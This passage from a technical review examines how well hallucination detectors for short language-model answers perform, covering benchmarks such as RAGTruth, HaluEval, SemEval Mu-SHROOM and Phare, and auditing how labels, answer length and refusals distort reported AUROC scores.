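Many checkers are trained on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses that Niu and colleagues collected from six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Each question-answering prompt contained a question about an everyday matter and three retrieved passages.

Two people independently marked the hallucinated words in each response. They agreed on whether there was a hallucination in 91.8% of responses, but their agreement on the exact words was only 78.8%. They also classified each error as either a contradiction of the source or an unsupported addition, and as either evident or subtle. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions, so a checker that looks only for contradictions would miss many errors.

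RAGTruth's answers to questions average 119 words, and the number of hallucinated passages per answer rises from 0.21 in the shortest third to 0.87 in the longest. Excluding the most extreme lengths, even answers in the shortest third have roughly 20 to 90 words, so the data contains almost no answers like "1912" or "Yes" for training a checker. This may be one reason why the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on RAGTruth did little better than guessing on SQuAD, where answers are shorter.

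Training did help on RAGTruth itself. The table shows results on its question-answering portion.

| Checker | Share of hallucinated answers caught | Share of warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with a written prompt | 91% | 33% |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 35% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 76% | 62% |

GPT-4 Turbo detected more hallucinations than the fine-tuned model, but two-thirds of GPT-4 Turbo's warnings were false alarms. The fine-tuned model may have an advantage partly because it learned the annotators' rules for borderline cases. A developer with different rules would not get the same benefit.

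### HaluEval and cues in the answer

HaluEval is another common source of training data. It contains 30,000 examples of answers, summaries and dialogue replies, each with a source text. Half the responses are faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half as deliberate hallucinations.

In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small text classifier, on 21,000 of these examples and tested it on 4,500 others, with and without the source text.

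| Task | F1 with source | F1 without source | AUROC with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.988 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.944 |

(The F1 for summaries may be slightly too high. The reported accuracy was 0.94, which on evenly balanced data allows an F1 of at most about 0.94.)

Dialogue was the hardest task. Chundru and Biswas attribute this to shorter, more implicit replies, with fewer words that match the source. In the two-turn example, the reply "Nine" shares almost no words with the passage that could establish who was nine and when.

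The results without the source are more worrying for short answers. On question answering, removing the source lowered the classifier's F1 by only one point, so it could judge nearly all the answers without the text that was supposed to support them. Chundru and Biswas take the overall fall in F1, from 0.91 to 0.82, as evidence that the classifier compares responses with their sources. This is convincing for summaries, where F1 without the source was 0.73, close to the 0.67 that flagging every response would give on balanced data.

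Chundru and Biswas suggest that the invented answers often contain implausible names or numbers. The classifier might also recognize ChatGPT's style, because ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinations. Clues in the style would not help detect errors that another model makes by itself. Neither kind of clue can replace a comparison with the source. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30, the answer "30 days" changes from wrong to right even though its wording stays the same.

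The classifier also did barely better than chance on unfamiliar material, with an AUROC of 0.515 on 106 biomedical claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence. A standard entailment model, which had no HaluEval training and so had not learned that dataset's particular clues, had an AUROC of only 0.65 on HaluEval.

### Judge models and probes

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) compared text-based checkers with probes and uncertainty scores. Its judge models read the source, question and answer and decide whether the source supports the answer. It tested Qwen3-4B as a judge before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4-mini without extra training.

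The tests covered RAGTruth's long answers and Qwen3-4B's answers to questions from SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 keeps SQuAD's short reference answers but adds questions whose answers aren't in the passage. The model was given the passages, unlike the models in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.

| AUROC | SQuAD 2.0 | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of uncertainty scores | 0.690 | – |
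| Best probe on Qwen3-4B | 0.784 | 0.880 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 | 0.777 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, no training | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, fine-tuned | 0.870 | 0.935 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, no training | 0.846 | 0.888 |

On SQuAD 2.0, a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states detected errors much better than Qwen3-4B did when asked to judge the answers. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B as a judge worked better still. Without any labeled examples, GPT-5.4-mini came within 0.024 of the fine-tuned judge, so it may be the most practical choice for a developer who has few.

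Every checker tested on both sets did worse on SQuAD 2.0. Answer length may contribute, but the two sets also differed in their questions, their sources and the models that wrote the answers. Parchiev and colleagues warn that trained detectors may need recalibration in a new subject area.

They also tested an earlier check, which judges from the question and passage alone whether the passage contains an answer. On this check, Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.924 without training and 0.957 with it. The untrained model was much better at judging whether a question had an answer in the passage than at judging its own answers. With short answers, this check avoids the need to rewrite a fragment, but it can't detect a wrong answer to an answerable question.

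The two checks complement each other. Parchiev and colleagues combined them in a system that answers questions from memories of long conversations. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, converted to answers per 1,000 questions.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 624 | 376 | 0 |
| Both checks | 508 | 133 | 359 |

The checks removed about 65% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, a better trade-off than Obeso and colleagues' probes achieved on SimpleQA, but the memory system's task was easier because its checker could consult the stored conversations. The cutoffs for these checks were also chosen using scores from the test questions, so a system in use might not match this result.

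### Confidence signals when the model has a passage

OpenHalDet compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets. None of the detectors checks the answer against a passage, but the results show how well they work when the model is given one. The datasets include SQuAD 2.0, CoQA and RAGTruth, which have passages, and TriviaQA, which does not. CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, with follow-up questions like those in the two-turn example. Li and colleagues excluded refusals and had GPT-4o-mini label each remaining answer by comparing it with reference answers.

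| AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B / Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 | CoQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.73 |

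The three methods that use the model's output were clearly worse on SQuAD 2.0 than on TriviaQA, while the probe lost only 0.01 to 0.03. One possible reason is that a passage makes almost any answer taken from it probable, whether or not it fits the question. Many errors on SQuAD 2.0 are probably answers to questions that the passage can't answer, so the probe may have had the easier task of recognizing such questions. It was also trained on other examples from each dataset, so these scores don't show how it would do on a dataset it wasn't trained on. It did noticeably worse on CoQA's conversations than on SQuAD 2.0's single questions.

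Some of the low AUROCs in the benchmark may be inflated. None is below 0.50, even though many detectors were close to guessing, so Li and colleagues may have reversed the outputs of detectors that did worse than chance. Small test sets are another problem. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test had only 64 pairs of right and wrong answers.

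Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a passage more directly by changing the passage and keeping the question the same. They took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and for 3,000 of these had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible false information. Fanar-1-9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B then answered each question 15 times with no passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading one.

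In nearly every sample, the models tended to answer a question correctly when given a correct passage and incorrectly when given a misleading one. Since the misleading passage supplied a wrong answer, the wrong answers probably agreed with one another, in which case resampling could not detect them.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers used the logits of the K highest-scoring candidates for each token:

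uncertainty = K ÷ (sum of the K logits + K)

Higher logits mean lower uncertainty. The example about the president lists five candidate tokens for the start of the answer. With no context, their logits add up to 107.15, which gives an uncertainty of 5 ÷ (107.15 + 5), or 0.045. With the false statement about Oliver Trump as context, the logits add up to 144.65, and the uncertainty falls to 0.033.

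The most revealing questions were those a model mostly answered correctly with no passage but incorrectly with a misleading one. The misleading passage contradicted something the model could otherwise recall, so a useful signal should have shown higher uncertainty. Instead, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B. The comparison used only the most confident tokens in each answer. It also compared distributions of uncertainty, so it doesn't show how much a detector's AUROC would fall.

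An entailment check would also pass these wrong answers, because the misleading passage supports them. Catching such errors requires checking the passage itself, for example against a second source. Zhou and colleagues propose probes to remedy unreliable uncertainty signals, but they tested the probes on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and math questions, not on the misleading passages. On TriviaQA, the best probe for each model beat the average log-probability of the answer's tokens by only 0.01 to 0.04 AUROC.

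### Finding evidence after the answer

Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 workshop, tested checkers that had to find their own evidence. Forty-three research groups received questions with answers from instruction-tuned models in 14 languages and had to mark the hallucinated parts of each answer.

People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Liu and Chen, 2025) discusses an answer that says Petra van Stoveren won an Olympic silver medal, when she had won gold. One annotator might mark "silver" and another "a silver medal". The task's organizers kept such disagreements as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each part of the text. They made hard labels from the parts that more than half had marked.

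If two of three annotators mark "silver" and the third marks "a silver medal", the soft label is 1 for "silver" and 1/3 for "a" and "medal". The hard label covers only "silver". The task scored hard labels by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = characters marked by both ÷ characters marked by either

If a system marks "a silver medal", only 6 of those 14 characters are in the hard label, so its IoU is 0.43 even though it found the error. This boundary problem mostly disappears with a one-word answer, because the system only has to decide whether to mark the word. For soft labels, the score was the rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character.

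Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, measured how much retrieved evidence helped. Their system searched the web, had a language model pick out text that the results did not support, and then located that text in the answer. It had the best average rank across the 14 languages. The table shows results on the English test set with GPT-4o-mini.

| Evidence | IoU | Correlation |
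|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Search using the question | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Search using the answer's claims | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Searching with the question worked about as well as searching with the claims. This is encouraging for short answers, because an answer like "1912" is useless as a search query on its own. Searching with the claims could still help when the answer adds details that the question didn't ask about.

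The method of locating errors mattered as much as the evidence. When Huang and colleagues turned the evidence into a network of facts and checked each claim against it, IoU fell to about 0.2. The system identified false facts reasonably well but was very unreliable at matching them to the right words.

Liu and Chen also found that extra knowledge helped GPT-4o-mini in every development language except Chinese. This knowledge consisted of the model's own answer, which it wrote first, and a summary of a Wikipedia search result. They added both together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, added outside evidence to SelfCheckGPT. Their approach had an average IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.57 across languages.

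Several groups imitated the annotators by combining judgments. Liu and Chen ran their model 12 times per answer, each time in a different expert role, and estimated each word's probability of being hallucinated as the share of runs that marked it. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one model pick out suspect text and three others vote on it, and their system ranked first in Arabic and Basque. When Huang and colleagues combined five systems, correlation rose by about 5% on average, but IoU fell by about the same amount. Combining judgments therefore helps more with estimating disagreement than with choosing exact boundaries.

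The evidence is weak for Huang and colleagues' claim that their approach is more accurate than people. Team members who labeled the English validation set had an average IoU of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for their best system. But they did not have the reference texts that the official annotators had used, and they may have followed different guidelines. The scores also measure agreement with the official labels, which is not quite the same as finding false statements.

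Those labels also had problems. Liu and Chen point out that the annotators' instructions defined a hallucination both as content the reference doesn't support and as text that is "more specific than it should be". A true but unnecessary detail could meet the second definition. The Chinese answers included garbled text with inconsistent labels, and a baseline that marked every word as a hallucination ranked seventh out of 26 on the Chinese data.

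## Audits of what detection scores measure

A detector's AUROC depends on the labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Most researchers label answers with software that compares each one with a reference answer. Random labeling errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, but systematic ones can raise it if the detector responds to the same feature of the text that causes the errors. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found this problem with a common labeling method and several well-known detectors.

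### How word overlap labels an answer

The method is ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of this series divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

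Following earlier studies, Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as right if its F1 score was at least 0.3. The table applies this rule to three examples from their paper.

| Question | Model's answer | Reference | F1 | Label from ROUGE | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 1813 | 0.15 | wrong | right |
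| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Elevation | Relief | 0 | wrong | right |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | right | wrong |

The first answer has 12 words and shares only "1813" with the reference. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 1/12, so its F1 is 0.15. With a one-word reference, a right answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1). "It was published in 1813" passes with 0.33, but adding "first" before "published" lowers the score to 0.29, which fails. Any right answer of six or more words fails in the same way. Janiak and colleagues found that ROUGE's most frequent error was penalizing answers for their length.

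### Checking the labels against people

The alternative is to have another language model judge each answer. Janiak and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the question, the reference and the answer, and had it reply "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". They then compared both methods with human judgment on 200 answers that Mistral-7B-Instruct gave to NQ-Open questions. Three people assessed each answer, with high agreement (kappa = 0.80). The following counts match the published rates.

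| | Answers flagged as hallucinations | Correct flags | False alarms | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| Judge model | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

ROUGE and the judge model both found nearly all of the 70 answers that people considered wrong, but ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 that people considered right. Its agreement with people was barely better than chance (kappa 0.14, against 0.72 for the judge model).

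The researchers chose cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these are not error rates for typical answers. It is also unclear how they selected the cases. Both methods caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, but if they had disagreed on every answer, only one of them could have caught each hallucination. The sample must therefore have included many answers on which they agreed.

The problem is also large on the full datasets. On NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge, so ROUGE must have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge accepted.

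About a quarter of the judge model's flags in the human study were false alarms. The judge also agreed less with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, on TruthfulQA (kappa 0.71) than on the other three question sets (0.85 to 0.94), so Janiak and colleagues dropped TruthfulQA. Many of the results that make resampling look weak come from TruthfulQA, so unreliable labels may explain part of that apparent weakness.

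### Six detectors rescored

Janiak and colleagues scored six detectors twice, once with each set of labels. Three measure uncertainty: perplexity, semantic entropy, and length-normalized entropy, which averages uncertainty over sampled answers without grouping them by meaning. The other three measure how spread out the model's hidden states are. EigenScore compares several sampled answers, while LogDet and effective rank use a single answer. The researchers prompted the models to answer "as briefly as possible" but gave no examples.

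| AUROC on NQ-Open, ROUGE labels → judge labels | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.709 → 0.700 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.521 → 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.778 → 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.816 → 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.825 → 0.632 |
| LogDet | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.511 → 0.515 |
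| Number of words or tokens alone | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.834 → 0.616 |

The last row explains most of the pattern. ROUGE marks long answers as wrong, so a detector that only measures length seems excellent when tested against ROUGE labels. EigenScore and effective rank both correlated strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89), and they lost much of their apparent performance when the labels came from the judge instead.

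The paper says perplexity's AUROC for Mistral fell by 45.9%, which overstates the change. The AUROC fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584, and the researchers divided that drop by the new value. Dividing by the original value gives 31%, and the paper uses that method when comparing prompts with and without examples. The margin above the 0.5 expected from guessing is more informative, and it fell from 0.352 to 0.084.

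Using ROUGE to label answers inflated some detection scores and lowered others. On TriviaQA with Llama, replacing ROUGE's labels with the judge's raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832 and the score for perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The harm from using ROUGE was greater for Mistral, probably because its answers were more often long despite the instruction to be brief.

Adding five example questions with brief answers to the prompt narrowed the gap between ROUGE-based and judge-based scores. Without examples, EigenScore's average AUROC for Llama was 0.763 with ROUGE labels and 0.686 with the judge's labels. With examples, it was 0.761 and 0.746. Labels based on word overlap, such as ROUGE's, are less misleading when a model answers in a word or two, though they still count "elevation" as wrong when the reference answer is "relief".

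For some of these AUROCs, the researchers may also have reversed the scores of detectors that did worse than guessing. No AUROC in the paper is below 0.5. Perplexity rose with answer length for Llama but fell with it for Mistral, yet its AUROC was above 0.5 for both, even with labels that treated long answers as wrong.

Bad labels can misdirect research. For example, Janiak and colleagues adapted effective rank as a new detector, and it looked promising when they tested it against ROUGE labels, but it did not reliably track hallucinations when they used the judge's labels.

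### The cutoff is part of the problem

Replacing ROUGE with another automatic similarity measure does not solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues compared five such measures with the judge's labels, and ROUGE had the highest AUROC for both models, at 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of exact words, had 0.77 and 0.73.

So ROUGE ranks answers fairly well, and many of the errors come from applying one cutoff to answers of very different lengths. For one-word references, checking whether the answer contains the reference would accept the full sentence about 1813, but it would also accept "not 1813" and still reject "elevation". The harder cases therefore need a judge model or a person.

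This criticism does not directly affect semantic entropy's mean AUROC of 0.79 on sentences, because Farquhar and colleagues used word overlap only in their supplementary tests.

### Answer length as a detector

Length remained a useful signal even with the judge's labels. The table averages AUROC over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

| Average AUROC, judge labels | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
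|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| Answer length | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Effective rank | 0.638 | 0.611 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.617 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.520 | 0.544 |

The length of a single answer beat three of the six detectors for Llama and four for Mistral. Semantic entropy was clearly better than length for both models, but its lead shrinks when length is also measured over ten samples. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten samples scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, against 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy.

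Wrong answers may be longer because a model that doesn't know the answer adds background and qualifications. When Janiak and colleagues prompted Mistral for concise answers, the median wrong answer was nearly three times as long as the median right one. When they prompted it for detailed answers, the medians were almost identical, so length alone could hardly have separated right answers from wrong ones. A system that forces every answer into one or two words would also remove most of the difference in length, since a wrong year, for example, is usually as long as the right one.

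The evidence does not settle whether length causes errors. Accuracy fell from 70% with the concise prompt to 60% with the detailed one. The paper describes length as a contributing cause in its main text, but as a consequence of other processes in its appendix. A detailed answer also contains more claims, which gives the judge more chances to find a mistake even if the main answer is right.

### Refusals counted as hallucinations

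Janiak and colleagues' judge could label an answer as a refusal, but their scoring counted refusals as hallucinations. A detector is therefore scored as correct when it flags "I don't know" as a hallucination.

The effect depends on how often a model refuses. On NQ-Open without examples, refusals made up only about 3% of Mistral's supposed hallucinations and 7% of Llama's. Adding examples to the prompt raised Llama's refusals from 139 to 692 out of 3,610 questions, or about 27% of its supposed hallucinations. Suppose a detector ranked all these refusals as more suspect than every right answer, but could only guess about the answers that were actually wrong. Its AUROC would be

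0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.64

That score is about as good as those of several detectors in the table, even though this detector could not identify any false statements.

### Separating doubt from confident error

Kim and colleagues examined how often published work fails to distinguish hallucination from uncertainty. They surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them the study's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said researchers should make the distinction, but only four said their own work did. The sample is small, but their review of 91 papers found a similar pattern. It classified only 23% as making the distinction, and it classified *The Illusion of Progress* as treating all errors alike.

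The researchers then ran 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used their rewording test to separate recoverable errors from the rest. If no attempt corrected an error, they classified it as expressed doubt if the model ever expressed uncertainty, and as unrecovered otherwise.

They classified the errors twice. The first round used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The second added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The scores and miss rates below are averages across the seven methods that estimate uncertainty.

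| | Unrecovered errors | Recoverable errors | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Suspicion score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Suspicion score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by detectors, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
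| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Allowing "I don't know" cut unrecovered errors from 36% to 4% of all labeled errors, so the model had been guessing in most of these cases. However, a single "I don't know" across the attempts was enough to change the label, so the model might still guess on most attempts. The experiment also reclassified only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so it does not show how many right answers would become "I don't know" if a developer added the instruction to every prompt.

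On average, the seven detectors missed about half of the remaining unrecovered errors. The standard deviation across detectors was 34 percentage points, so some probably caught most of these errors and others caught very few.

In both rounds, the detectors gave their highest scores to questions labeled as expressed doubt. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because an admission of doubt is not a hallucination. That conclusion is too strong for the second round, because each label applies to a question rather than to the answer the detector examined. At least 30 of the 32 percentage points labeled as doubt in that round came from questions on which the model had expressed no doubt in any first-round attempt, including its original answer. A detector that flagged one of those original answers had correctly identified a confident error.

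The result supports the narrower conclusion that uncertainty-based detectors work better on questions where a model will readily output "I don't know" than on those where it keeps its answer. Some of the errors these detectors catch could therefore be avoided more easily by changing the prompt.

### Which signals find unrecovered errors

Kim and colleagues also grouped the uncertainty-based methods by the kind of signal they use. Methods that use hidden states or other internal signals caught the largest share of unrecovered errors, and more of these than of recoverable ones. Methods based on doubt expressed in the wording caught the fewest, as one would expect, since these answers express no doubt.

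This fits the evidence that probes can sometimes detect errors that a model repeats consistently. But only four methods use internal signals and only two use expressed doubt, and one method belongs to both groups.

The comparison also does not report false alarms. A miss rate is calculated only from wrong answers, so a method that flagged every answer would have a perfect score. Some methods may have caught more unrecovered errors only because they used a lower cutoff. Comparing one method's miss rates for different kinds of error is safer, because the cutoff stays the same.

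The kind of error matters most when a system tries to correct what it flags. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 2% to 4% of the unrecovered ones. Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% of unrecovered errors. Rewording a question takes little work, so Kim and colleagues recommend trying it before adding a search system. Of the 91 papers they reviewed, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, and most of those had not tested whether rewording would fix the errors.

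### Confident errors about facts the model knows

Some recoverable errors are also hard to detect because the model generates them with high certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured how common such errors are in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. As in the hydrochloric acid experiment, a model counted as knowing an answer only if it was right six times out of six. One attempt used greedy decoding and five used a temperature of 0.5. Each attempt followed three worked examples, and the answer had to match the reference exactly. Models were usually right on every attempt or on none. On TriviaQA, Llama was right all six times on 66% of questions, never right on 31%, and sometimes right on 3%.

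They then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and only one worked example. Some introductions imitated a nervous user, and others asked for accuracy. After a request for truthful and accurate responses, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across models and introductions, the new prompts caused errors on about 4% to 6% of the known questions from TriviaQA and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions.

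To check whether the "known" label was meaningful, the researchers shifted the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the information. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known TriviaQA questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones, so the two groups do differ. But the shift failed to correct most errors in both groups, so it can't confirm the label of any single question.

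Finally, they measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the cutoff for high certainty.

That range is a share of errors on questions the study classed as known to the model, not of all hallucinations. For the base version of Mistral, 65% of TriviaQA questions were in this class. A realistic introduction caused errors on about 5% of those, and 18% of these errors had high certainty according to token probability. High-certainty errors of this kind therefore occurred on about 0.6% of all TriviaQA questions, and the same calculation gives about 1.1% for Natural Questions. By comparison, Mistral never correctly answered 32% of TriviaQA questions and 64% of Natural Questions, and the study did not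 measure how many of those errors had high certainty.

The 9% to 43% range also can't show whether instruction tuning makes confident errors more common, because each model had its own cutoff. On Natural Questions, the share of errors counted as confident by token probability fell from 40% in base Mistral to 29% in the tuned version. With the same cutoff for both models, the tuned model's share looks higher, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of at least 0.9, while about 20% of base Mistral's had at least 0.5.

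### Doubtful labels among the confident errors

Exact matching can mistake a valid alternative answer for a confident error. *HACK* reports a manual check of 40 supposed hallucinations, only one of which exact matching had wrongly rejected. Mislabeling was more common with tuned models. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier study by the same group (Simhi and colleagues), used a series of rules to remove between 10% and 45% of the apparent hallucinations. The rules excluded, for example, synonyms of the reference answer and responses that gave no answer.

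Some doubtful cases remained. The paper prints six examples of high-certainty hallucinations, and at least two of the answers are defensible:

- Gemma-2-9B answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area. The reference was "biodiversity", but species richness is the more exact term.
- The tuned version of Gemma named Molly Parker as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference was June Lockhart, who had the part in the 1960s series, but Parker played it in the 2018 remake.

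Six chosen examples can't show how often labels are wrong, but they do suggest a bias. A model tends to be more certain of valid answers, so valid answers mislabeled as errors are likely to collect among the high-certainty "errors". That group is small, so a few wrong labels can make up a large share of it.

### How much the categories depend on the test

Other researchers could choose different paraphrases or cutoffs and classify the same errors differently. Kim and colleagues accept this for unrecovered errors, but argue that the labels settle at about ten paraphrases, where the kappa with the full set's labels is about 0.8, and that changing the decoding settings has little effect. Llama produced identical text under two settings only 34% of the time, but the label was the same 85% of the time.

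They also checked whether the paraphrases gave away the answer. On average, a paraphrase made the right answer no more probable than the original question did, for both recoverable and unrecovered errors.

These checks show that more paraphrases of the same kind would change little, but they don't cover other kinds of prompt. *HACK* shows that an introduction with no information about the question can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a different introduction might also correct some of the errors that paraphrases didn't.

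A related objection is that the results follow from the definitions. If no rewording can fix an unrecovered error, we should expect methods based on rewording to fail. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods were given only the original question, and that methods that use no rewording also did worse at correcting unrecovered errors. This is a good answer for methods that don't reword, but the objection still partly applies to those that do.

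The main concern with high-certainty errors is the cutoff used to define them. Simhi and colleagues chose the cutoff that minimized the combined number of certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural proportions, right answers would far outnumber errors, so the best cutoff would be lower and more errors would count as certain. Their choice was therefore stricter, and they also found high-certainty errors across a range of other cutoffs. These results establish that such errors exist, but no particular percentage is meaningful, because the figure changes with the cutoff and the measure. For base Mistral on Natural Questions, it was about 40% with token probability and 20% with semantic entropy.

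The confident errors could also be noise. If so, two different introductions should produce confident errors on mostly different questions. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions with confident errors under both introductions by the number with confident errors under at least one. The table shows two of the results, using token probability to measure certainty.

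| Overlap between two introductions | High-certainty errors | Lowest-certainty errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 36% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B (base), Natural Questions | 27% | 23% | 6% |

The paper emphasizes the comparison with random errors, which shows a large difference in every model. The lowest-certainty errors are a fairer comparison because they were also selected by certainty. Compared with those, confident errors are clearly more consistent in the tuned models, but the difference is often small in the base models.

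Simhi and colleagues also propose measuring separately what share of high-certainty errors each method catches. Methods based on certainty did much worse on these errors than on others, while probes did nearly as well on both. The poor result for certainty-based methods is partly due to the researchers selecting the errors for high certainty. The probe result is more useful because the selection did not guarantee it.

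### What a fair test would report

A fair test of a detector for short answers would use answers in the form the intended system will give. If the system answers in a phrase, a test on full sentences measures a signal from length that won't be there in use. A judge model can supply most of the labels, but people should check a random sample of them, not just disputed cases, and the results should include how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects an answer. The test should also report the AUROC of answer length alone, because a detector that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computation.

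An audit should count refusals separately from right and wrong answers. It should divide the remaining errors by whether they change when the model answers again and whether rewording the question recovers the right answer, and it should state the number of attempts and the temperature. For high-certainty errors, a curve over many certainty cutoffs is more informative than one percentage.

Each kind of error also needs its own AUROC, measured against the same right answers. The overall figure is just a weighted average:

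overall AUROC = Σ (share of errors of this kind) × (AUROC for this kind)

Take the shares that Kim and colleagues found when they allowed "I don't know", and suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.90 for expressed doubt, 0.75 for recoverable errors and 0.50 for unrecovered ones. Its overall AUROC is

0.32 × 0.90 + 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.79

If a second detector matched it on the first two but reached 0.90 on unrecovered errors, its overall AUROC would be 0.80. The second detector would be far better on the errors that are hardest to correct, but the two overall scores would be almost equal.

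Measuring that difference requires a large test. If 4% of errors are unrecovered, a test needs about 2,500 wrong answers to include 100 unrecovered errors, and rewording each of those questions ten times requires 25,000 more answers. The 200-question samples in some detector studies would contain only a few unrecovered errors, too few to show whether a detector can find them.

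## Short answers and detectors in deployed systems

Developers often want short answers because they cost less, arrive sooner and fit on a small screen. They usually ask for them in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages. This instruction can change how often a model states something false.

### Phare's test of concise prompts

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, measured this effect with a benchmark called *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). *Phare* tested 17 non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on questions in English, French and Spanish.

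The questions came from satirical websites such as The Onion, and from ironic or misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the paper's example of a failed answer, a model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

The researchers used four neutral prompts and four concise ones. A typical neutral prompt was "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user." The concise prompts told the model to answer "briefly", "in a few words", "in a concise manner" or "in a short manner".

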